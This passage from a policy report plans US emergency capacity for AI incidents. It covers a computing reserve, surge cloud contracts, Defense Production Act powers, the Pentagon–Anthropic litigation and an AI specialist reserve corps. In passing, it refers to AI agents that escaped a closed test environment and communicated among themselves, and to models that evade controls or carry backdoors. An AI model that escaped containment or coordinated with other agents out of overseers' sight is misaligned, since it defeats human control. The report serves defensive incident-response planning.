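The reserve's first tabletop exercise took place on 21 August 2024, nearly three years after the blueprint. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, brought together 20 experts, mostly from federal agencies and national laboratories. No cloud provider or AI company took part. The scenarios were a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier.

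The *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes two disagreements about what the reserve was for. The first was how severe an emergency had to be before the reserve responded. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and the reserve clearly should not respond to all of them, but waiting for another COVID-19 would leave it unused for decades. The second was whether the reserve should support research, such as predicting how volcanic ash affects the climate, or operations, such as choosing evacuation routes. An AI crisis would mostly call for operations, because defenders would need programs repaired within hours and would have little use for research published months later.

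Legal authority was the more serious obstacle. Participants thought that engineers could solve most technical problems fairly quickly with enough attention. But an agency might need months to get permission to share its computers or data with another agency, even during a crisis, and might need a new law or a presidential order. Some agencies must publish their data and others must keep theirs private, so they would struggle to work together.

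These findings are credible because most participants came from the agencies and laboratories that run the government's large computers. The exercise is weak evidence on speed, though, because the participants only talked and did not stop any jobs, move files or give outsiders passwords. Cohen and Patel recommended more realistic exercises, modelled on FEMA's, and asked for companies and emergency managers to take part.

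### What became of the plan

The reserve now has a pilot program office under NITRD, which coordinates federal research on computing. Its stated job is "to envision a pathway" to rapid access, with resources and approvals in place beforehand. It took the Strategic National Stockpile as its model. Its members include the Departments of Defense and Energy, the National Institutes of Health and NSF, but not FEMA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would probably be among the first to need the reserve.

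The latest activity the office lists is a March 2025 workshop on using computers to support emergency decisions. The SCI Institute at the University of Utah, which hosts the workshop's website, describes the reserve in the future tense ("will be"). The plan seems to have stalled, so relying on it in an emergency would be unwise.

A better-funded body has since taken on some of the same work. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models from many providers. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, compared with the $4 million the council wanted for its office and platform. The centre's announced purpose is research, but it will coordinate providers and run a single portal, both of which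 an emergency reserve needs. Adding emergency duties to it would probably be quicker than building a second platform.

### Three ways to hold the capacity

A government can keep its own machines idle, take over machines that other people normally use, or arrange for companies to provide capacity on call. The times in the table are estimates because neither the council's plan nor the exercise produced a measured activation time.

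| | Idle government machines | Shared machines | Commercial capacity on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation time | Minutes to hours | Hours to days with authority in place, months without it | Hours if the company keeps machines free, otherwise uncertain |
| Security | Strongest, can be cut off from the internet | Weak unless engineers prepare a separate section | Varies by company and site |
| Obsolescence | Worst | Moderate | Least for the government |
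| Who loses access | Nobody during the crisis | Scientists and other regular users | The company's other customers |

Machines held idle in reserve are suited to the most dangerous work, such as replaying an attack. The July agents escaped from a closed test environment, so investigators need computers with no route to the internet for this work. Some of the evidence may also be secret. The United States has little computing capacity of this kind. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 GPUs for classified work, and its chief data officer called this a "really huge" amount of capacity for the Defense Department's classified networks. Commercial data centres had tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs that year.

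Idle chips become outdated at the same rate as busy ones. If they are used only in emergencies, for 30 days a year, they run 8% of the time and still need replacing every few years. Agencies short of computing will also ask to use them. Letting CAISI run tests that it can stop within minutes would be a good use of the spare time and would keep the staff in practice. But once people depend on the machines, an official has to cut off their access in an emergency before the full reserve is available.

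Shared machines avoid that waste because they work all year. The operator needs a way to clear them:

1. The scheduling software warns each running job that it must stop.
2. The job saves its progress to disk.
3. Engineers remove the users' data from the machines and block outside connections.
4. Responders load their models and tools and begin.
5. After the emergency, the old jobs restart from the last save.

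The interruption itself wastes little computing time compared with the loss of the machines afterwards. If 20,000 GPUs stop without warning and their jobs save every two hours, each GPU loses an hour's work on average, or about 830 GPU-days in total. If responders then keep the machines for a month, the regular users lose 600,000 GPU-days. A fair scheme would tell users beforehand which jobs can be interrupted and give those who accept the risk more time in normal months. The council's extra 20% is similar, except that it compensates the agency.

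Preparing step 4 in advance saves the most time. NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a set of slides on the lessons of 2020, recommends putting data, programs and agreements in place before they are needed. For an AI crisis, that means a trusted model and forensic tools that engineers have already run on the machine. Step 3 is harder because research computers have many outside users and open connections. It would be safer to certify one section for sensitive work beforehand than to secure the whole machine in a hurry.

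Commercial providers have the newest chips and pay to replace them, though they presumably pass that cost on in their prices. However, hardly any of their capacity is free. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) puts data centre availability at about 1%. That figure probably measures space for rent rather than idle chips, but it suggests the market is tight. An estimated 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026, mainly for lack of electricity. A company that promises thousands of GPUs within hours must therefore leave them unused or push other customers off, and the contract has to specify which.

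Those customers may need their computers during the same emergency, for instance if a backdoor forces them all to change models at once. Taking a server away from a hospital to examine the model it has just abandoned would do more harm than good.

A disaster can also damage the data centres themselves. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A reserve should have machines in several places and from more than one company, but duplicating everything would roughly double the cost.

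### What 20% yields at Solstice

The Department of Energy is building a data centre called Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle. According to Mahmood, it is planned to hold 100,000 GPUs and expected to open in 2026. Under the council's 20% rule, the department would buy 20,000 more. In an emergency, responders would get at least those 20,000 and probably many more.

OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour, at about 630,000 GPU-days, gives an idea of how far that would go. The calculation assumes that Solstice's chips are as fast as OpenAI's:

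| GPUs given to responders | Share of the enlarged system | Days to finish the review |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17% | 32 |
| 45,000 | 38% | 14 |
| 60,000 | 50% | 11 |
| 120,000 | 100% | 5 |

The extra 20,000 GPUs would cut the review from 90 days to about a month. To finish in two weeks, responders would have to take another 25,000 from regular users. If the department promised 20% of the original 100,000 instead of buying extra chips, all 45,000 would come from those users. The government would also have to settle its rights with Nvidia and Oracle before displacing any of them.

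Moving the data could take longer than searching it. OpenAI's records fill about 50 petabytes. Sending them to Solstice would take 46 days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, or almost five days over ten such connections. For a search this large, responders would do better to use computers at the site where the records are stored, if they can trust the owner. A distant reserve is more useful for jobs that need many calculations on little data, such as replays and tests of a suspect model.

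### Dividing the work

The four jobs need more than one design. Suspect models belong on isolated government machines. Replays do too, but they need more GPUs than a government is likely to leave idle, and they can usually wait a few days for a certified section of a shared machine. Commercial clouds are the natural place for code repair and for defenders' models, because much of the software and many of the defenders are already there.

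The idle part of the reserve can be small because responders can reuse GPUs. Unlike a mask stockpile, it does not have to grow with the wait for the next supply. If responders need 500 GPUs from the first hour, 500 idle ones are enough whether the shared machines arrive after three days or ten. A faster changeover would reduce the idle stock only if shared machines could arrive within that first hour. If a yearly exercise showed that Solstice could hand over 500 secure GPUs within an hour, the government would not need to keep any idle.

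## Contracts and legal powers for priority access to cloud computing and AI models

Companies own most of the computers and nearly all the leading AI models that responders would need in a crisis. A government can agree on terms with these companies beforehand, or it can wait and use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. A contract takes longer to prepare but is more dependable, because the DPA cannot supply a security clearance or a tested model.

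### The clauses of a surge cloud contract

Suppose an agency wants 5,000 GPUs for 30 days, starting within 12 hours of a call.

The **quantity** clause should guarantee a specific number of GPUs, of a named chip type and at named sites, or, for an AI model, a specific number of requests per minute. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the AI developer Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A figure like that limits the department's spending but doesn't guarantee any capacity on the day of an attack.

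**Activation time** needs a start and an end that both sides can measure. It could start when a named official sends the order and end when the responders' own test program is running on all 5,000 GPUs. If it ends when the provider has cleared the machines, responders may still wait a day for passwords. The agency should also require a trial activation before it pays the full fee, since the vaccine capacity HHS reserved at Emergent proved mostly unusable.

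The **price** has two parts, a standby fee and a charge for use. OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour cost about $71 per GPU per day, which can serve as a rough rate. A provider that kept the machines idle all year would give up:

5,000 GPUs × 365 days × $71 ≈ $130 million

If the provider instead rents them to customers who accept interruptions for a 20% discount, the fee only has to cover the discount, or about $26 million a year. Thirty days of emergency use would add about $11 million. The 20% is a guess, and a provider would also want a profit. The contract should fix both prices in advance, because the agency will have little bargaining power once an emergency begins.

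Security authorization can take longer than everything else in the contract. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before receiving the Top Secret facility clearance that let it support classified projects. Its model Claude also needed authorization under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government data. The agency should not pay a standby fee until the provider has the approvals the work requires.

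A clause on **permitted uses** should list the emergency tasks, name the model version that will perform them, and include a test to confirm that it does. In 2025 CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve this, but responders may not have time for that during an outbreak.

Contracts should also put exceptions to usage limits in writing. A senior defence official told the California court that Anthropic had expected the department to call for real-time authorization for any exception to its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Whichever account is right, agreeing exceptions in advance would avoid having to decide by telephone during an attack what a model may do.

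The **data handling** terms set where the responders' data stays, who can read it and how long each side keeps its logs. A supplier can provide a model without seeing the responders' work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts to Claude and cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. The supplier should also promise not to delete its records during an investigation.

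The **displacement** clause should identify which customers will lose their machines and which, such as hospitals, will keep them. The provider's contracts with the displaced customers must allow the interruption, or those customers could sue. Unlike a rated order, an ordinary contract doesn't protect the provider from such lawsuits.

Finally, the **release** clause sets an end date, names the official who can extend it, and requires the provider to wipe the machines before returning them to other customers. The price could rise after every 30 days to discourage the agency from keeping the GPUs for other uses.

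Few, if any, government cloud contracts with terms like these are public. The stalled plan for a national computing reserve called for similar agreements, but a planner would still have to write most of the clauses from scratch and would have no published record of how often providers meet them.

### Signing with several suppliers beforehand

A suitable legal form is the indefinite-quantity contract. The government promises to buy a small minimum, and the supplier promises to fill orders up to a stated maximum at agreed prices and terms. An official can then order without negotiating a new contract. If several suppliers have signed, the official can order from whichever has working machines. The Defense Department has had a cloud contract of this kind with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022. For a surge reserve, the minimum would have to include the standby fee, since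 suppliers otherwise have no reason to keep capacity available for orders that may never come.

HHS began placing rated orders for ventilators only in April 2020, although GAO had recommended 12 years earlier that it consider preparing such orders in advance. Buying AI is slow even in normal times. Mahmood describes how the Defense Department must label each expense as research, procurement or maintenance, although a supplier of AI software does all three at once. Purchases have stalled for months, and officials have cancelled some. The department can avoid part of the ordinary process through more flexible agreements called "other transactions", but many civilian agencies have no authority to use them and could have to start an ordinary procurement during an attack.

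### What the Defense Production Act can compel

If no contract exists, or the supplier won't agree to one, the government can turn to Title I of the DPA. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though his analysis gives the government's arguments considerable weight.

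The first power lets the government put its order ahead of others for the same product. Agencies use it regularly in defence procurement, including for software and IT services, and its legal basis is well established. For an AI model, the company would answer the government's requests before other customers'.

The second power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. This power is largely untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have hardly used the allocation part since the Korean War.

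Under a Commerce Department regulation, a supplier may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. A cloud company would therefore find it hard to refuse an order for GPUs that it rents out every day. It would have a better case for refusing to build an isolated cluster with security-cleared staff if it had never offered one. An advance contract could remove that defence, because the company would already be supplying the service.

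How strong the government's position is depends on what it demands:

| Demand | Government's argument | Company's argument | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, ahead of other customers | The act plainly allows it | Little, if the terms are the usual ones | Well established |
| The same model without the contract's limits on use | The model is unchanged and only the terms differ | The limits are part of the service, and nobody can buy it without them | Contested |
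| A model retrained without its safeguards | The act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This is a new product, and the order may violate free speech | Contested, and harder for the government |

Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government on the second demand. On the third, he points to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge refused one of those requests because Congress had not granted the authority. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the DPA. Courts are also sceptical when an agency claims sweeping power from an ambiguous statute, and this would hurt the government's case more the further its demands moved from existing products.

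Investigators of an AI incident could easily run into this uncertainty. They may want a model that will read attack material, or a copy without safeguards so they can see what it can do. If the developer has such a version but has never supplied it to anyone, both sides would have a reasonable argument about whether it is an existing product.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not safe for either. The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use its tools within the law.

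On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can bar a company from defence contracts, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

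Anthropic refused. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the DPA threat on 27 February and instead chose the designation and a government-wide ban. Because the administration never issued a DPA order, the dispute produced no ruling on whether the act can force a company to accept new terms.

The courts ruled instead on the designation, under two laws. On 27 August the California court found the designation unlawful under the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process.

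On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. They found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and they rejected its free speech claim.

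The DC Circuit majority worried that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are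 a weak basis for a forecast.

The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

Reserve planners can learn most from how quickly access ended. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately on 27 February. HHS announced that it would disable the model, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to do this beforehand. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. An agency whose emergency plan relied only on Claude could have lost access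 in an afternoon without any computer failure.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold access or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a fair concern for any reserve, and it applies equally to a government that can cancel access overnight. The surge contract could require both sides to continue service for perhaps 90 days after either gives notice. The government would have less freedom to drop a supplier it distrusts, so the clause would need an exception for cases where there is evidence that the model itself is dangerous.

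### When the supplier caused the incident

A company whose model caused an incident may be the main supplier of the tools for investigating it, as OpenAI was in July 2026. An agency can prepare by reserving enough capacity to lose any one supplier. If several suppliers hold equal shares:

total to reserve = GPUs needed × number of suppliers ÷ (number of suppliers − 1)

For the agency that needs 5,000 GPUs, with the standby fee calculated earlier, this gives:

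| Suppliers | GPUs at each | Total reserved | Standby fee per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with no protection | 5,000 | 5,000 | $26 million |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | $52 million |
| 3 | 2,500 | 7,500 | $39 million |
| 5 | 1,250 | 6,250 | $32 million |

More suppliers make the spare capacity cheaper, but each one needs its own security approvals, tests and trained users, and the table does not include those costs. Two cloud companies that offer the same suspect model count as one supplier here, however many GPUs they have.

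The contract should state what happens if the supplier comes under investigation. The supplier would have to preserve its records, provide the model to an outside team, and give up control over what that team publishes. A supplier is more likely to accept these terms before an incident, when it doesn't expect to be investigated.

An agency could also keep a copy of the model on machines it controls. Anthropic already supplies models to defence systems that it can't access afterwards. The copy would still work if the company cut off service, but it would give thieves another place to steal the weights. The agency would also have to test and install every new version, or its copy would become outdated. If the model itself were under suspicion, a copy couldn't be trusted to investigate it, so the agency would still need a model from a different developer.

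### When several agencies reserve the same chips

Suppose a provider can free up 10,000 GPUs in an emergency and promises 5,000 each to three agencies. It can keep its promises if only one or two agencies ask for their GPUs. If a compromised model forces all three to act at once, either one agency gets nothing or all three get less than they planned for.

A DPA rating doesn't resolve this, because suppliers fill orders of the same rank by delivery date. Energy policy has a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* describes five presidential determinations issued together in April 2026, covering electricity grids, coal, gas, petroleum and large energy projects, and raises the question of which will take priority.

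One federal office could keep a register of every GPU that providers have promised, by site and type of chip. Officials would also need to rank the uses in advance, perhaps putting a hospital's defences ahead of a replay that can wait. An exercise in which all the agencies activate their contracts on the same day would reveal whether providers had promised the same GPUs to more than one agency.

The register also has drawbacks, because companies regard their capacity as a trade secret and the list would be very useful to an attacker. Giving each agency its own chips would avoid some of these problems, but reserving 15,000 GPUs instead of 10,000 would raise the standby fees from $52 million to $78 million a year. The extra money is probably worth spending only on work that cannot wait.

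President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used Title VII of the DPA to collect some information of this kind. It made AI companies report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The government has since rescinded the order. Under a new order, the government could ask cloud providers what they have promised and to whom. Such an order would probably meet opposition, because Republicans called even the 2023 reporting rules overreach.

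### The case against relying on emergency powers

An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) is a poor substitute for a contract when responders have only hours to act. Refusing an order can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company that objects to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do this within days, so the government might lose access halfway through the response.

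A company could find it harder to challenge a government order in court during a real emergency. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion of Anthropic while the case continued, because it would not lightly override the Defense Department during an active military conflict. Such deference makes compulsion more dependable for the government, but a company wrongly subjected to an order may wait months for a remedy.

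Officials can also threaten to use the act outside an emergency. The February demand came out of a contract negotiation, not a shortage of AI models, and Hegseth said the department had many other vendors. His threat supports Grabow's complaint that the act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential power. Companies that expect such threats have a reason to avoid government work, or at least to avoid building the secure services that a later order could require them to provide.

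Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to a Cold War production law. Congress could do the same for emergencies by specifying who may demand access, to which models, for how long and at what price. A narrow law would give companies more certainty, but it might not cover the crisis that happens, and Congress would need to update it as AI changes.

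There is still a case for keeping Title I as a backup, because a company might refuse every reasonable offer during an attack on hospitals. The most defensible use is to put a rating on a contract that both sides have already negotiated. The rating would protect the supplier from lawsuits by displaced customers and give the agency priority on terms it had already tested. Even if Congress let the act lapse, the agency would still have a contract for its 5,000 GPUs.

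## Building a reserve of AI specialists

An agency with 5,000 GPUs in reserve still needs people who know what to run on them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 paper by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, examines how the US government could bring them in within days. It concludes that most of these specialists work outside government and that the usual ways of hiring them take months.

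### Which specialists an incident needs

LawAI sorts the experts into eight categories. An appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, for people who protect data centres and stored model weights. The study lists the expertise that each of its seven crisis scenarios would require. Counting how often each kind of expertise appears in these lists gives a rough idea of whom a reserve would call on most.

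| Expertise | Typical task in an incident | Scenarios that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Find out what a stolen or suspect model can do | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Explain why a model evaded its controls or hid its reasoning | 6 |
| Multi-agent interactions | Find out whether agents are working together, and stop them | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Trace where a model is running, then roll it back or shut it down | 4 |
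| Adversarial defence | Find and remove a backdoor | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Check whether someone tampered with the training data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Compare a model's security controls with official standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards | 0 |

The zero is odd, because in one scenario attackers jailbreak a commercial model to design a pathogen. The counts are therefore only a rough guide, but they are a good reason to recruit evaluators first. Specialists in multi-agent systems should come soon after, since OpenAI's incident leaders did not realise before the Hugging Face attack that their agents were communicating.

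Some of the most useful people know two fields, such as AI and biology. They can explain a model's behaviour to a biologist and a biologist's worries to an engineer. Officials and experts told LawAI that such people are exceedingly rare. Specialists from different fields take longer to develop a shared vocabulary than most crises last, so a reserve has to find people who know both fields in advance.

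### Why the study prefers temporary staff

LawAI gives several reasons for relying on outside experts who serve for days or weeks. The government could not afford hundreds of permanent specialists at market salaries, and its pay ceilings would probably prevent it from paying that much. People who work on the newest models know more about them than people who left the industry two years ago. The government can also change the mix of outside experts as threats change, which is hard with permanent posts.

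A rough calculation shows the difference in cost. Mahmood reports that the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000 a year. At that rate, 200 permanent specialists would cost $100 million a year. Suppose instead that 200 reservists train or serve for 20 days a year, at the top federal base rate for consultants, about $163,000 a year or $627 a working day:

200 people × 20 days × $627 ≈ $2.5 million

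The reserve would cost about a third as much as permanent staff per day of work, because other employers pay the reservists' usual salaries. In total it would cost one-fortieth as much, but the permanent staff would work 13 times as many days.

A reserve also can't fully replace permanent staff, who are needed to choose the reservists, give them tasks and notice when their advice is wrong. CAISI, the federal team that tests AI models, had slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI studied it in 2025. A sudden intake of 200 experts would give each of them about ten people to supervise. The government can hire permanent staff in modest numbers, but keeping them is harder. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 technologists for its AI Corps in 2024, and a number have since resigned or taken the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation.

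### Four routes into government

Federal agencies can already bring in outsiders in several ways. The three that involve hiring skip the usual competition for jobs, but LawAI finds they still routinely take three to six months.

| Route | Who is eligible | What work they may do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Almost any technical work | 3–6 months, sometimes a year |
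| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | Only work that the agency's regular employees do not do | Often months, because each post needs an internal review |
| Schedule A appointment | Usually anyone, depending on the rule | Broad, and may overlap with regular employees' work | Usually weeks to months |
| Contract | Employees of the contractor | Advice and technical work, but not government decisions | Up to 2 years for a new contract, weeks to 2 months for an order under an existing one |

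The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an organisation lend a federal agency an employee who has worked for it for at least 90 days. The two negotiate who pays, and the lender can keep paying the whole salary, so the expert may cost the government nothing. A borrowed expert can lead a project but cannot supervise federal employees. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended once for up to two more. METR could probably lend staff, but companies such as Google DeepMind are not eligible, which excludes most of the people who build the leading models.

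An agency can certify a new organization to lend it staff only once it has a particular person to borrow. The certification is then permanent and may be valid for other agencies too, so borrowing one evaluator from each important non-profit in a quiet year would save time later. The lending organization can still end the assignment at any time, including on the first day of a crisis.

**Expert and consultant appointments** are open to company employees and independent researchers. Someone who works only when called can remain appointed indefinitely, and someone who waives federal pay can keep drawing an outside salary. The main difficulty is that appointees may not do the work of regular employees or fill staff shortages. An agency that already has two model evaluators may therefore be unable to appoint ten more this way, so the rule could cause the most trouble for agencies that have begun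 to build their own teams.

Agencies also have little practice making such appointments on a large scale. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021, and its inspector general found that the agency had no documented process for recruiting them.

**Schedule A** is a set of rules for filling jobs when the normal examination of candidates is impractical. One rule covers any "critical hiring need" and looks well suited to a crisis, because it allows work that regular employees also do. LawAI thinks an agency might be able to use it within days or a couple of weeks. However, an appointment lasts 30 days and can be extended only once, by another 30, and nobody may serve more than 60 days in a year. A reservist who spent ten of those days training would have 50 left. Another rule lets university teachers serve for up to 130 working days a year.

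The government must pay Schedule A appointees itself, on its ordinary scale, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, can create a new Schedule A rule without asking Congress. A rule for AI emergencies would probably be the fastest legal improvement available.

An agency can avoid many of the hiring rules by using **contractors**. In a case of "unusual and compelling urgency" it can skip full competition, and a protest from a losing bidder does not stop the work. A protest like this held up servicing of the ventilator stockpile in 2019. The agency could also redirect experts already under contract, if their contracts allow it, or sign "zero-hour" contracts under which specialists wait on retainer and bill only for the hours they work.

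LawAI's experts estimate that even under a contract signed in advance, an order takes weeks, and at worst one or two months. For a crisis that lasts days, the agency would have to place a standing order beforehand, so that one telephone call could start the work. It would also need employees who can judge the contractors' work, because contractors may not direct federal staff or make government decisions. Without AI experts of its own, the agency could easily end up accepting whatever the contractors recommend.

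### Clearances, citizenship and shares

A **security clearance** can take longer than the hiring. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. It costs the agency more than $5,000, a small sum compared with the expert's salary. Suppose a model evaluator volunteers on the first day of a crisis. The agency needs three months to hire her, six to clear her and about three weeks to issue a badge and a laptop. She starts after almost ten months if the agency does these one after another, or after nearly seven if it hires and clears her at the same time.

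An interim clearance can save several months. One expert told LawAI that the Defense Department had recently begun issuing them in days or weeks. Other agencies restrict what holders may see so heavily that an interim clearance is of little use. Even with a full clearance, an expert who moves between agencies may wait weeks or months for the second agency to accept it. A reserve that serves the whole government would need agencies to agree in advance to accept each other's clearances.

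Agencies often disqualify candidates for using illegal drugs in the past year, even marijuana that is legal in the candidate's state. Some agencies tolerate use from several years ago, while others tolerate almost none. LawAI suggests common guidelines and more waivers for people with scarce skills.

**Citizenship** excludes many more. Only US citizens can get a clearance, and non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. LawAI's study leaves out non-citizens, so its recommendations would not bring in a large part of the available talent. An uncleared section of the reserve, open to foreign researchers, would probably solve part of the problem. The outsiders who examined OpenAI's agents in July 2026 worked on company transcripts, and such evidence isn't necessarily classified. The uncleared section could handle incidents at private companies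 and test models that anyone can download, which would free cleared members to work on military and intelligence systems.

Shares make it difficult to use company employees in the reserve, because they can create conflicts of interest. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or outside employer. Much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares that employees receive over several years, and these can create a conflict even before the employee owns them outright. An engineer with OpenAI shares could hardly investigate OpenAI. An engineer from a competitor might also have a conflict if the findings could lead customers to switch between the two companies. Few people would sell their shares to qualify for two weeks of government work.

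Agencies can grant waivers case by case, or keep an expert away from certain information and decisions. These personal rules mostly don't apply to contractors' employees, although the agency must still prevent the contractor from gaining an unfair advantage. Experts are banned for life from representing others before the government in a matter they worked on in government. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology interprets this ban broadly and warns its staff that they may be unable to work on the matter at all when they return.

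Federal pay is less of an obstacle to short service than to a career. Mahmood puts the 2025 ceiling at $195,200 on the ordinary federal pay scale and $250,600 for senior executives. Someone who earns $500,000 would lose a lot over a year at those rates, but not much over two weeks, and nothing if their employer made up the difference.

### The proposed National AI Reserve Corps

Most of these delays matter less if the government completes the paperwork before a crisis. LawAI therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps. A programme office would recruit members by skill, obtain their clearances, check for conflicts of interest and handle requests from agencies. LawAI thinks only this one of the study's recommendations might be enough by itself.

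Members would be special government employees, a status for people whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. The status relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules and lets members keep an outside salary while they serve. If a crisis runs unexpectedly long, a member who passes 130 days keeps the status for the rest of the 365-day period, so the limit should not force people out halfway through a response. The criminal ban on working on matters that affect one's own finances still applies in full, so the status would not make it easier for an engineer to investigate her own employer.

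The study also recommends job protection like that of military reservists, without working out the details. The most important detail is whether an employer may refuse to release someone. If employers may refuse, the government can't depend on volunteers being available, but if they must release people, they may discourage their best staff from joining. OPM and a host agency could set up a corps without a new law, but they could hardly make private employers hold jobs open, so job protection needs an act of Congress.

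Joint exercises matter because civilian experts from different organisations may never have worked together. Former officials warned LawAI that such groups easily get confused about who is in charge, and its study suggests training perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside the large AI conferences that many members already attend. Each exercise should include the agencies that would use the corps, because in 2020 even FEMA's own staff often did not know how to bring a decision to the officials in charge, and a visiting researcher would find that harder.

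The study compares four possible hosts without choosing between them:

- The White House has prestige, which helps recruitment, but it lacks the staff to run a large operation, and a new president could lose interest.
- The Department of Energy has many scientists and long experience of working with universities and companies, though emergencies are not its main job.
- DHS has legal powers for emergencies and already runs a surge force for disasters. Several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it.
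- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISI, which understands the work but is small and has little experience of crises.

The case for NIST would be stronger if CAISI had more money. A draft House bill from June 2026 would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

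NIST could recruit and train the experts and leave DHS to call them up. That would use the strengths of both agencies, and researchers who dislike DHS might still join. It would also split responsibility between two agencies, as happened with HHS and FEMA in 2020, so the plan would have to specify who gives reservists their orders from the first hour.

### The Tech Force Reserve and the bills of 2026

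A reserve could build on the Trump administration's US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. The programme places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, and it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. That is more than 35 for each place in a cohort, which suggests that many technologists will consider government work, though it doesn't show how many of them can find a backdoor in a model.

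Mahmood proposes adding a part-time Tech Force Reserve, whose members would also be special government employees. Congress would give the Defense Department $100 million for a pilot, to cover pay and clearances. The department could start a smaller pilot under existing law.

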